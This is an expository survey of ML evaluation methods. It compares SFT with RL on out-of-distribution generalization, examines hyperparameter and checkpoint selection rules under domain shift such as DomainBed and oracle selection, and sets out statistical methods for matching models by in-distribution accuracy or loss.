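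In the card game, the model combines four cards into a formula that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, but in the out-of-distribution test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Each task had a text version and one with images. The RL runs started from a model that had already gone through some SFT. The table shows success rates for the card game and accuracy per step for navigation, both under the changed rules.

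| Task | Starting point | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

A fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is far larger than the gaps between optimizers or LoRA variants. Several groups have since narrowed or reversed the gap between SFT and RL, but most did so by changing the training data. Their work shows that the outcome depends on more than the training objective, but not that a wider hyperparameter search would have closed the original gap.

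Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They kept the SFT learning rate at 0.00001 throughout. After training on answers alone, a Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles but none in which the prompt renamed the four moves. When they graded its answers to a renamed version using the old names, it scored 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instructions, which had never varied in training.

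Varying the names of the moves during training raised accuracy on puzzles with renamed moves from zero to 84–92%. Adding worked reasoning to the training examples raised it to 97–100%, compared with 55–76% for RL. The reasoning examples also helped on larger puzzles.

The comparison with RL has weaknesses, though. On Sokoban, the RL-trained Llama model solved only 43% of puzzles of the kind it had trained on, so RL had not learned the task properly. The worked reasoning came from another model that had been trained with RL on these tasks, so the SFT models were partly copying what RL had found. Lin and colleagues also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the test conditions.

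The amount of training data also matters. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen models on mathematics and tested them on twelve other reasoning tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B, RL raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per question scored lower, but RL had trained on eight answers per question. SFT came close to RL when they gave it as many correct answers as RL had produced, about 39,000, and matched RL when they also added about 98,000 incorrect answers to equal RL's total. SFT outperformed RL with the best mixture, which took 90% of its answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model.

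This corrects an unequal comparison, much as giving two optimizers the same number of trials does. But most of the answers in the winning mixture came from the RL-trained model, so producing it required running RL first. For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) likewise attributes the gap between RL and SFT to the data, and tries to narrow it by filtering the SFT examples.

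Software errors have also distorted these comparisons. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which several methods seemed to beat the standard sequence of SFT followed by RL. Some of the gains came from bugs in the training framework, and after researchers fixed them, the standard sequence did best.

### Training length and learning rate in fine-tuning

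The clearest evidence on tuning concerns how long SFT runs. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reproduces the original result when RL is compared with the final SFT checkpoint. But in the tasks it covers, the best early SFT checkpoint generally did at least as well out of distribution as RL. RL mostly restored out-of-distribution ability that the model had lost during further SFT. This fits the Sokoban experiments, in which accuracy on the renamed moves rose briefly and then collapsed.

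Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the opposite pattern when training on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. After one pass through 20,480 examples, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved greatly at mathematics but little or not at all at several other tasks, which matched earlier reports that SFT doesn't generalize. When they trained for eight passes, performance on many of the other tasks first fell, then recovered and ended above the original model's. Accuracy rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test.

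Repeated passes raised the score even when the number of steps was fixed at 640. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. Ren and colleagues found that the dip also appeared when the learning rate was constant instead of decaying, though its depth and timing changed. Only the most aggressive schedule, with twice the learning rate, no decay and 16 passes, caused a broad decline that included mathematics.

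These figures compare SFT with the untrained model, not with RL, so they refute the claim that SFT cannot generalize but don't show which method generalizes better. Accuracy on the coding test also depended on data quality, falling to 20.4% with the same schedule but lower-quality solutions. The training that improved reasoning also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests.

The best stopping point for SFT was early in one set of tasks and late in the other, so no fixed number of passes over the training data is fair to SFT in general. The difference probably comes from the data, because a model trained on short answers to an unchanging prompt can learn to ignore the instructions, while long reasoning takes many passes to learn.

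The learning rate is also central to a related dispute about forgetting, the loss of abilities a model had before fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that SFT forgets more than RL across several datasets and model families. With a high learning rate, SFT reached the target score but forgot severely. With a low rate, it forgot less but missed the target even after more passes over the training data. RL reached the target without a noticeable loss elsewhere. If this holds generally, tuning the learning rate cannot make SFT match RL on both the target task and forgetting.

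*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes far less forgetting than people think. It notes that some earlier studies of forgetting used a fixed training recipe, while others chose the learning rate only by performance on the new task. It also cites a 2026 experiment in which, contrary to *Retaining by Doing*, smaller learning rates reduced the damage to general abilities and kept the new-task score comparable.

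Choosing hyperparameters only by their score on the new task can exaggerate forgetting, even when the search is wide. Suppose one learning rate gains 20.0 points on the new task and loses 8 on older ones, while another gains 19.8 and loses 1. Researchers following the usual rule would pick the first for its extra 0.2 points, then report that SFT lowers scores on older tasks by 8 points. More trials would not help, because the better setting was already found and rejected.

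## Choosing which trial represents a method when the test data differ

A wide search leaves dozens or hundreds of trained models per method. When the test data come from a different distribution than the training data, the model with the highest validation accuracy may do badly on the test data, so choosing by validation accuracy can discard the best model. The experimenter then needs a selection rule, a criterion for picking the one trial that represents the method, and the choice of rule can change which method ranks first.

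Most of the evidence comes from domain generalization, in which a model trains on data from several distributions, called domains, and is tested on one it has not seen. The PACS dataset, for example, has four domains: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Researchers train on three, test on the fourth, and repeat this with each domain as the test domain.

### Three selection rules

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) defines three rules for choosing which trial represents a method. Suppose the test domain is sketches and the search covers 20 hyperparameter settings.

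- **Pooled source validation.** The experimenter sets aside a fifth of the paintings, cartoons and photographs, trains one model per setting on the rest, and picks the model with the highest accuracy on all the set-aside images together.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation.** For each setting, the experimenter trains three models, each without one of the three training domains, and scores each model on the domain it missed. The setting with the highest average score wins, and the experimenter retrains it on all three domains. The 20 settings require 60 training runs before the final one.
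- **Oracle selection.** The experimenter trains one model per setting, scores each on labelled sketches, and picks the best.

Pooled source validation assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that the training and test domains are all drawn from a wider population of domains. Oracle selection needs neither assumption, but it uses data that a deployer would not have, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark methods. They include it to show how good the available models are when the choice is well informed.

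No selection rule that uses only data from the training domains can choose the right model for every test domain. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this with two models that disagree about one image and two possible test domains that contain only that image. The first model's answer is correct in one domain, and the second's is correct in the other. The rule has the same training data in both cases, so it makes the same choice and is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random can't guarantee the right choice in both either. Real shifts are less extreme, so a rule can still work well in practice, but only if its assumption about the shift is roughly true.

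*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes importance-weighted cross-validation, which experimenters can use when they have test inputs without labels. It gives more weight to validation examples if similar inputs are more common in the test data. This corrects for a change in which inputs occur, but not for a change in their correct answers.

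### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed called DomainBed to compare domain generalization methods under all three rules. The baseline was empirical risk minimization (ERM), or ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss over the training examples regardless of their domain. The other 13 methods were designed for shifted data. For instance, CORAL pushes the network's internal features toward the same mean and covariance in every domain, and invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains the network toward features on which the same final classifier is best in every domain.

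The seven datasets were PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita, DomainNet and two artificial ones made from handwritten digits, Rotated MNIST and Colored MNIST. For each method and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran a random search of 20 trials over both shared hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and the method's own. They repeated the study three times with new hyperparameter draws, initial weights and data splits, and trained 58,000 models in total. The table shows the average accuracy of six of the methods across the seven datasets.

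| Method | Pooled source validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| SagNet | 67.2 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
| Mixup | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| MMD | 63.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 |

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's table, CORAL beats ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation, which contradicts their conclusion that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any rule. The conclusion holds for the other two rules. They also report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant, but with three repetitions a real difference of a point could easily go undetected.

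For their other headline result, they compared tuned ERM with the best published result on each of four datasets. ERM averaged 81.9 and the published results 81.6, although the best published method was ahead by 2.3 points on PACS. This comparison is less informative about training methods because some of the earlier work used a smaller network, ResNet-18. Moving ERM from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 added about 3.7 points, more than any of the 13 specialized methods added under any rule.

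Many of those methods add a penalty to ERM's loss that can be set near zero, so they include ERM much as Adam includes momentum SGD. IRM and MMD nevertheless finished below ERM under all three rules. The search is a likely reason, since IRM's penalty weight ranged from 0.1 to 100,000 and 20 trials had to cover that range along with the learning rate and the other hyperparameters. DomainBed is good evidence that these methods don't help much at a budget of 20 trials, but weaker evidence that they do harm.

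The order of the methods was not very stable either. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz posted an earlier version of the study in 2020 that compared nine methods, and in it MMD had the highest average accuracy under both leave-one-domain-out and oracle selection. In the final version, MMD came second to last under leave-one-domain-out. Its DomainNet accuracy had dropped from about 39% to 23%, and the standard error of 9.5 points on the lower figure suggests that one of the three repetitions failed.

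The choice of selection rule moved the averages more than the choice of method usually did. If a paper reported its new method under oracle selection but took ERM's score from pooled source validation, any of the 13 alternatives would appear to beat ERM, because even the lowest oracle average (66.9) is above ERM's 66.6.

### When the rule rejects the best model

On Colored MNIST, the rule for choosing a trial can hide what a method can do. The task is to sort colored digits into two classes. Color agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another, and 10% in the third, so a model that relies entirely on color scores 10% on the third domain.

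When the third domain was the test domain, pooled source validation selected an ERM model that scored 10.0% and an IRM model that scored 10.2%. Under oracle selection, the scores were 28.7% for ERM and 58.5% for IRM. IRM had produced models that relied much less on color, but pooled source validation did not select them because they did worse on the training domains, where color is a good clue. The selection rule therefore determines whether IRM looks about as accurate as ERM on this dataset or far more accurate. More trials would not have changed this for someone without data from the third domain.

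Leave-one-domain-out validation fails here in a different way. When the test domain is the one where color agrees with the label 90% of the time, the relationship between color and label is reversed between the two training domains. A model trained on one of them and scored on the other does worse than chance if it uses color. Leave-one-domain-out validation therefore tends to favor hyperparameter settings under which the model learns nothing, and ERM's accuracy on that test domain was 50.0%, compared with 71.7% under pooled source validation. Colored MNIST accounts for about 60% of the difference between ERM's averages under the two rules. On natural images, leave-one-domain-out validation still did somewhat worse, most clearly on Terra Incognita (41.4% compared with 46.1%).

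### How oracle selection rewards a larger search

Suppose a search produces n models that are all equally good, and that the score of each is its true accuracy plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If the experimenter reports the highest score, the formula for the expected best of n trials gives an expected excess over the true accuracy of σ · eₙ, where

eₙ = ∫ z d[Φ(z)ⁿ]

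and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z.

| Models | Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 200 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

With σ equal to one point, a method that gets 200 trials will appear about 0.9 points better than an equally good method that gets 20. This is as large as CORAL's lead over ERM under pooled source validation. The excess keeps growing with more trials, but slowly, and going from 200 to 1,000 adds only half a standard deviation. In practice the excess is usually smaller than the table implies, because models scored on the same images share part of their error, and the shared part doesn't affect which model scores highest.

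Selection by pooled source validation also favors models that scored well by chance, but this luck mostly inflates the validation score, which nobody reports as the result. The test score comes from other data, so if all the models are equally good, the selected model's expected test score is the same after 1,000 trials as after one.

DomainBed limits the problem in two ways. First, it picks the oracle's winner on a fifth of the test domain's images and reports accuracy on the rest, so luck with the images used for selection does not raise the reported accuracy. Luck in training still can, because a model that happened to come out well for sketches really is better on sketches, even if another run with the same setting would not be. Second, DomainBed restricts oracle selection to the final state of each trial. Including every saved checkpoint would multiply the number of candidates. Gulrajani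 and Lopez-Paz point out that the restriction can also make oracle results too low, since the best model may have been an earlier checkpoint.

They reran ERM on PACS with 100 trials instead of 20. Accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.0% under oracle selection, fell from 85.5% to 85.2% under pooled source validation, and rose from 83.0% to 84.4% under leave-one-domain-out validation, which remained the lowest. The oracle's gain could come from better settings, or from noise alone if single scores had a standard deviation of about two points, and the averages can't show which. But a researcher who compared a new method after 100 trials with ERM after 20, both under oracle selection, would have found a gain of 1.3 points on PACS even if the new method were identical to ERM.

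*Moment Alignment* (2025) argues that selecting on the test domain, as the oracle does, is closer to real use because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from that domain. This is a reasonable point for someone who has such data, and a comparison that gives every method the same data and number of queries would answer their question. But they could also train on the data, which changes the problem. Small samples are also a poor basis for choosing a trial. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried restricting the size of the oracle's validation set and gave up because the results varied too much.

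### What later work has upheld and disputed

Later papers have largely kept DomainBed's selection rules but not always its hyperparameter search. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes pooled source validation and the oracle as the two most common choices. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) reports an oracle only for reference and fixes its other selection rules before examining the shifted data.

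Searches have often become narrower. *Moment Alignment* tried 5 settings per method instead of 20 to save time. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) fixed the learning rate at its default and did not tune dropout or weight decay, but still tuned the new method's own penalties. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) chose one setting on PACS and used it everywhere, citing concern that extensive tuning biases these benchmarks. Using one setting reduces the chance of picking one that did well by luck, but the fixed values may suit one method better than another.

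DomainBed's search was difficult to repeat exactly at first. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that the published code and random seeds generated different hyperparameter settings from those behind the published results. A new method run with the released seeds was therefore compared with ERM scores from different settings.

Several newer methods report higher averages than ERM, but the apparent size of their lead depends heavily on the selection rule. In *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report 71.7 for their method against 68.7 for ERM, both under oracle selection. They also tested variants of the method under both oracle selection and pooled source validation. The variant with the highest average under source validation scored 70.5 with the oracle and 66.9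 without it, so its lead over DomainBed's ERM falls from 1.8 points to 0.3. This comparison is rough because they used a smaller network than DomainBed on three of the datasets, which may have lowered their method's scores.

The leads over ERM are more convincing when pooled source validation chose the models. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports averages over four datasets, using ResNet-50, of 59.8 for ERM, 60.8 for Fishr and 61.9 for SAGM. SAGM's lead of about two points is larger than any method's in DomainBed under the same selection rule. Switching ERM's network to DeiT-S also raised its average to 61.9, so changing the architecture helped as much as the best of these training methods. ERM with DeiT-S did worse than SAGM on Terra Incognita but better on the other three datasets.

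Gupta and Sethi (2026), in *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, ran 384 trials on four datasets and picked checkpoints by source validation only. Their method scored below ERM on all four datasets, by an average of 1.61 points. They used fixed hyperparameters, so the result is weak evidence of how well either method could perform with tuning.

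DomainBed's main finding has held up in a weaker form. Ordinary training remains a strong baseline, and many published gains shrink when trials are chosen by a rule that a deployer could use. The stronger claim, that no method beats ordinary training by more than a point, was true of most comparisons in DomainBed but no longer holds across the field.

### Testing a selection rule on new datasets

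If the selection rule matters this much, researchers will try to design better rules. But a selection rule also has adjustable parts, and a researcher can tune it to a benchmark as easily as they can tune a training method. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) ran a study designed to avoid such tuning.

In a first experiment on PACS and a set of product reviews, Zaveri replaced pooled source validation with a score that combined the average and the worst leave-one-domain-out accuracy. Under the main search method, test accuracy changed by −0.121 points on PACS (95% interval −1.025 to +0.828) and by −0.344 points on the reviews (−0.651 to −0.045). The new score had no advantage on PACS and slightly reduced accuracy on the reviews, even though it used three times as many training runs per setting.

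The second experiment gave every rule the same 64 settings to choose from in each task, so no rule could win through a luckier search. The settings varied two learning-rate hyperparameters, weight decay, dropout, label smoothing and AdamW's β₁. Zaveri trained all 64 on VLCS and OfficeHome, looked at their test accuracy, and used what the results showed to design one rule with two steps:

1. Keep the 16 settings with the highest pooled source validation scores.
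2. Among those, pick the one with the highest average leave-one-domain-out accuracy minus its standard deviation across the held-out domains.

The second step favors settings that score consistently across domains. A setting that scores 70 on each of three held-out domains gets 70, while one that scores 80, 75 and 64 gets only about 66, despite its higher average of 73.

Zaveri then froze the rule and tested it on two datasets that had not been used to design it: Terra Incognita, with four camera locations, and SVIRO, with images of the rear seats of ten car models. For each of the 14 test domains, Zaveri trained the choices made by the rule and by pooled source validation with five random seeds each. Compared with pooled source validation, the rule gained 0.444 points on Terra Incognita and lost 0.251 on SVIRO. With the two datasets weighted equally, the average gain was 0.097 points (95%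 interval −0.685 to +0.960). The rule did better on five domains and worse on nine, with differences ranging from +2.7 points at one camera location to −4.3 for one car model. With all 14 domains weighted equally, the rule would have lost about 0.05 points.

The interval contains zero, so the study doesn't establish a benefit, but it doesn't establish that the rules are equivalent either. To show equivalence, a researcher must first decide how large a difference would matter, then show that the data rule out anything larger in either direction. Gupta and Sethi did this for two variants of their method, where a difference of −0.13 points passed the test with a margin of one point either way. In their comparison with ERM, the 1.61-point deficit was not statistically significant, but that alone isn't enough to call the two methods equivalent.

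Zaveri set no margin in advance. A margin of one point would contain the whole interval, but choosing it after seeing the result would prove nothing. One point is also too generous here, because the settings that pooled source validation picked on VLCS and OfficeHome were on average 0.943 points below the best of the 64. If the other datasets are similar, a gain of 0.960 would mean the new rule had closed the entire gap. The interval therefore allows for anything from moderate harm to about as much benefit as any rule could deliver. It also reflects only the variation between domains within two datasets, so the uncertainty about a third dataset is larger.

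On all 14 domains, the trial chosen by the new rule had a better leave-one-domain-out score than the trial chosen by pooled source validation, but it had better test accuracy on only five. The rule worked as designed, but the score it maximized predicted test accuracy poorly. Leave-one-domain-out validation has an inherent limitation here because it evaluates settings using models trained on fewer domains than the final model, and the best settings for those models may differ.

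Liu and colleagues used a similar plan to choose among checkpoints from a single run. They developed their rule on PACS, mainly to improve the model's probability estimates, and then tested it on OfficeHome and Terra Incognita. Accuracy changed by +0.213 points, with an interval from −0.059 to +0.502. They had not decided how to combine their two criteria before seeing the new results, so they call that part of the comparison exploratory.

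Zaveri's later analyses show the risk of using the same datasets to suggest a rule and to test it. Across all four datasets, a rule that kept 8 settings in the first step did worse than pooled source validation by 0.371 points, while the original frozen rule, which kept 16, did better by 0.086. The frozen rule's results on the 14 test domains seem to suggest keeping 8, because it had five wins and three losses when its choice ranked between second and eighth on pooled source validation, and no wins and six losses when its choice ranked lower. However, the rule with 8 makes different choices, so those counts don't measure how well it performs.

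Zaveri also compared ten rules by choosing the best one on three datasets and scoring it on the fourth, holding out each dataset in turn. Each chosen rule matched or beat pooled source validation on the three datasets used to choose it. On the held-out datasets, the differences were −1.857, +0.204, +0.205 and −0.251 points, an average loss of 0.425.

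## Matching models by in-distribution accuracy before comparing them

A training method can score highest on shifted data simply because its models are more accurate in general. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with two hypothetical classifiers. One scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on shifted data, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second has higher OOD accuracy, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, while the first's drops only 5. Matching controls for this by comparing OOD accuracy only between models with equal or nearly equal ID accuracy.

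Matching matters because in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy usually rise together. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models and found that OOD accuracy often increases linearly with ID accuracy when both are plotted on suitably transformed axes. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of the same test, the linear fit explained 99.7% of the variation. Changing the hyperparameters or the length of training moved models only along the line. If one method gets a better hyperparameter search than another, its models will therefore be further up the same line, and the raw OOD gap will reflect the quality of the search.

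### Averaging OOD accuracy within bins

The simplest procedure sorts all the models from a search into bins by ID accuracy, then averages the OOD accuracy of each method within each bin:

Ōₘₖ = (1/nₘₖ) Σ OODᵢ

For each method m and bin k, Ō_mk is the mean out-of-distribution accuracy of the nₘₖ models whose in-distribution accuracy falls in that bin. The gap between methods A and B in bin k is Ō_Ak − Ō_Bk. Naganuma and colleagues compared momentum SGD with Adam this way, using ten bins, each ten percentage points wide.

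Wide accuracy bins can make one method look more robust than another when the two are equally robust. Suppose every model's OOD accuracy is 18 points below its ID accuracy. Method A has five models with ID accuracies of 95, 98, 99, 99 and 99, which average 98. Method B's five models have 90, 91, 91, 93 and 95, which average 92. All ten fall in the bin from 90 to 100, where A's OOD accuracy averages 80 and B's averages 74. A appears six points more robust, although both methods' models lose the same 18 points under the shift.

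| Bin width | Bin containing both methods | A's mean OOD | B's mean OOD | A's apparent lead | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 to 100 | 80 | 74 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 95 to 100 | 80 | 77 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 95 to 96 | 77 | 77 | 0 | 2 |

Narrowing the bins removes the false lead but discards eight of the ten models. Regression can use them all. The experimenter fits

OOD = a + b·ID + c·M

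where M is 1 for method A and 0 for method B, so c estimates the difference between the methods at equal ID accuracy. Here the fit gives a = −18, b = 1 and c = 0. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image classifiers under gradually increasing shifts, uses a related calculation called partial correlation. Larger models had higher OOD accuracy, but the advantage could be explained by their higher ID accuracy once the analysis removed its effect.

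The false lead within a bin is roughly the slope b times the difference in the methods' mean ID accuracy, so bins must be very narrow when the slope is steep. Taori and colleagues tested models on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Even a one-point bin could therefore produce a false lead of several points. Publishing each method's mean ID accuracy beside its mean OOD accuracy would let readers check for this.

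### The probit scale and effective robustness

A straight line on ordinary percentages can't hold over the whole range, because accuracy stops at 100%. Miller and colleagues therefore apply the probit transform to both accuracies. The probit of p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. It is 0 for an accuracy of 50%, 1 for 84.1% and 2 for 97.7%, so equal steps on the probit scale correspond to smaller and smaller gains in percentage points near the top. The line is then

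Φ⁻¹(OOD) = a + b·Φ⁻¹(ID)

Miller and colleagues show why such a line might arise, using a simple model of the data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the input x is normally distributed around yμ with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier predicts the sign of θ·x, where θ has length 1. The quantity y(θ·x) has mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ, and the prediction is right when it is positive, so

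Φ⁻¹(ID) = θ·μ/σ

Now let the shift replace μ with αμ + βΔ and σ with γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. The same calculation gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD) = (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(ID) + (β/γσ)·θ·Δ

If θ does not depend on Δ, then θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d in d dimensions. So when d is large, the last term is close to zero, and every linear classifier lies close to a line with slope α/γ, whatever method trained it.

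The derivation also shows when the training method could matter. Pretraining data might contain information about the shift, so that θ is no longer independent of Δ. The shift might also change the covariance of the inputs by more than a constant factor, in which case regularization can make a linear classifier more robust. Miller and colleagues tested the effect of covariance by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. The line explained 93% of the variation when the noise had the same covariance as the images, but only 44% when the noise was equally strong in all directions.

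Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as a model's vertical distance from the line, measured in accuracy:

ρ(f) = OOD(f) − β(ID(f))

β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy x. They used the logit, log[p/(1 − p)], which behaves much like the probit, and fitted β only to 78 standard ImageNet models. Leaving out the models with robustness interventions prevents those models from pulling the line towards themselves.

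Suppose the baseline for the two imaginary classifiers is Φ⁻¹(OOD) = Φ⁻¹(ID) − 0.5. It predicts 63.4% OOD accuracy for the first, which has 80% ID accuracy, and 78.3% for the second, which has 90%. The first classifier scored 75% OOD, so its effective robustness is +11.6 points. The second scored 76%, so its effective robustness is −2.3 points.

In the real data, most robustness interventions had little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exceptions were some models trained on much more data, and their gains were small. On the dataset shifts, effective robustness was +2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, but −0.23 for a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images.

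Some studies divide OOD accuracy by ID accuracy instead. On the imaginary baseline, where every model has an effective robustness of zero, that ratio still rises with ID accuracy, from 0.79 at 80% to 0.87 at 90% and 0.96 at 98%. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a study of vision transformers, reports such ratios and checks them against distances from a probit line. The two measures give the same ranking for models with equal ID accuracy, but their rankings can differ otherwise.

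### Comparing checkpoints at equal loss

For language models, researchers more often match validation loss. They save checkpoints during training and find the point at which each method reaches a chosen loss ℓ. If two neighboring checkpoints have validation losses L₁ and L₂ on either side of ℓ, and losses O₁ and O₂ on other data, interpolation gives

O(ℓ) = O₂ + (O₁ − O₂)·(ℓ − L₂)/(L₁ − L₂)

The experimenter then compares O(ℓ) between methods. The checkpoints should come from the same stage of the learning-rate schedule, since rankings can change as the learning rate decays.

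Fitting a curve through many checkpoints avoids relying on one value of ℓ. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, use a shifted power law:

L_y ≈ K·(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are one model's losses on two datasets, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on the given data can reach on those datasets, and K and κ are fitted constants. A change to training that alters generalization at equal loss should move models onto a different curve. Across more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially, while changing the optimizer, learning rate, schedule or weight decay had little or no effect. However, the optimizer comparisons were judged from plots, without fitting separate curves, so a small shift could have gone unnoticed.

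Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, report a stronger regularity. They trained models with Adam, Lion, Adam-mini, Soap, Muon and Scion from the same starting point on the same text, tuning the learning rate separately for each. The validation losses of any two models differed by nearly the same amount on every part of the validation data. In the ideal case, with models A and B and any token d,

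L_A(d) − L_B(d) = C

Averaging over all tokens shows that C is the difference in mean loss. If two models have equal mean loss, C is zero and they have the same loss on every token. Matched models would then show no difference in loss, even on a test set that contained the same kinds of text in different proportions.

In practice, the optimizers agreed only approximately. After 2,000 steps, each of the other five optimizers scored above 0.95 on a measure of agreement with Adam, where 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues computed this measure from average losses over groups of tokens, and high agreement is easier to reach because some text is much harder to predict than other text. The optimizers could still differ consistently on a rare kind of text, and the pattern might not hold for models trained on text from a different source.

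Models with equal loss can still perform differently elsewhere. *Nexus* (2026) modifies an existing optimizer and reports nearly the same pretraining loss but better results on downstream tasks. It kept the base optimizer's hyperparameters, which Wen and colleagues had already tuned, so a poorly tuned baseline probably doesn't explain the improvement. *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* (2026) also modifies existing optimizers, and it improved downstream performance in language modelling and robot control without necessarily lowering the loss faster. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified classifier that the optimizer can matter at equal loss, though their experiments match training budgets instead of loss.

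### Too little overlap and noisy ID accuracy

Matching requires models from both methods with the same ID accuracy. Where there are none, the comparison has to rely on a fitted line, and the result depends on the line's slope. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* had 24 models with ID accuracies from 82.5% to 89.3%, which it describes as too few over too narrow a range to determine the line. Suppose two lines on the probit scale, with slopes of 0.9 and 1.1, cross at 86% ID and 72% OOD accuracy. Their predicted OOD accuracies differ by at most about one point within that range but by 2.3 points at 95% ID accuracy. An experimenter who extended the wrong line to evaluate a method with 95% ID accuracy could mistake the error for a gain in robustness.

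Noise in the measured ID accuracy creates a false gap even with perfect overlap and extremely narrow bins. With 900 test images and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/900), or one point. Suppose the true ID accuracies of method A's models average 94 and those of method B's average 90, each with a standard deviation of two points. A model of A that scores 92 was probably unlucky, while a model of B that scores 92 was probably lucky. If the distributions are normal, the expected true accuracy of a model with measured accuracy x is

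m + r(x − m), where r = s²/(s² + e²)

Here m is the method's mean, s is the spread of its true accuracies and e is the measurement error. With s = 2 and e = 1, r is 0.8. At a measured accuracy of 92, A's models have an expected true accuracy of 92.4 and B's have 91.6. If true OOD accuracy is always 18 points below true ID accuracy, A appears 0.8 points more robust.

Ordinary regression has the same problem, because noise in in-distribution accuracy makes the fitted slope too shallow. Increasing the test set to 10,000 images reduces the measurement error to about 0.3 points and the false gap to less than 0.1. Scoring all the models on the same images also reduces the bias, because they then share part of their error.

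### Uneven tuning and uneven search

Two models with equal ID accuracy may have reached it in different ways. If method A's best model scores 90% and method B's best scores 97%, a comparison at 90% compares a well-tuned model of A with a model of B that perhaps stopped early or had a bad learning rate. This is harmless if tuning only moves models along a shared line, as it did for CIFAR-10.2. But on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera traps, Miller and colleagues found that the weight decay used in fine-tuning changed the relation between ID and OOD accuracy. An apparent difference between methods on such data could therefore be due to weight decay.

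Stopping early can have a similar effect. Andreassen and colleagues found that pretrained models lie above the usual line relating ID to OOD accuracy early in fine-tuning and return to it by the end (cited in Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*). A model stopped partway through fine-tuning with one method may therefore look more robust than a fully fine-tuned model from another method with the same ID accuracy.

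The effects of unequal tuning can look like a property of the optimizer, as one result from language models shows. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) tests whether further pretraining works better with the optimizer that a model started with, AdamW or Muon. Keeping the same optimizer appeared to help at a fixed learning rate of 0.00005, but the effect disappeared when each combination used its own best learning rate. That comparison did not match models by ID accuracy, but matching would not have made up for the untuned learning rates.

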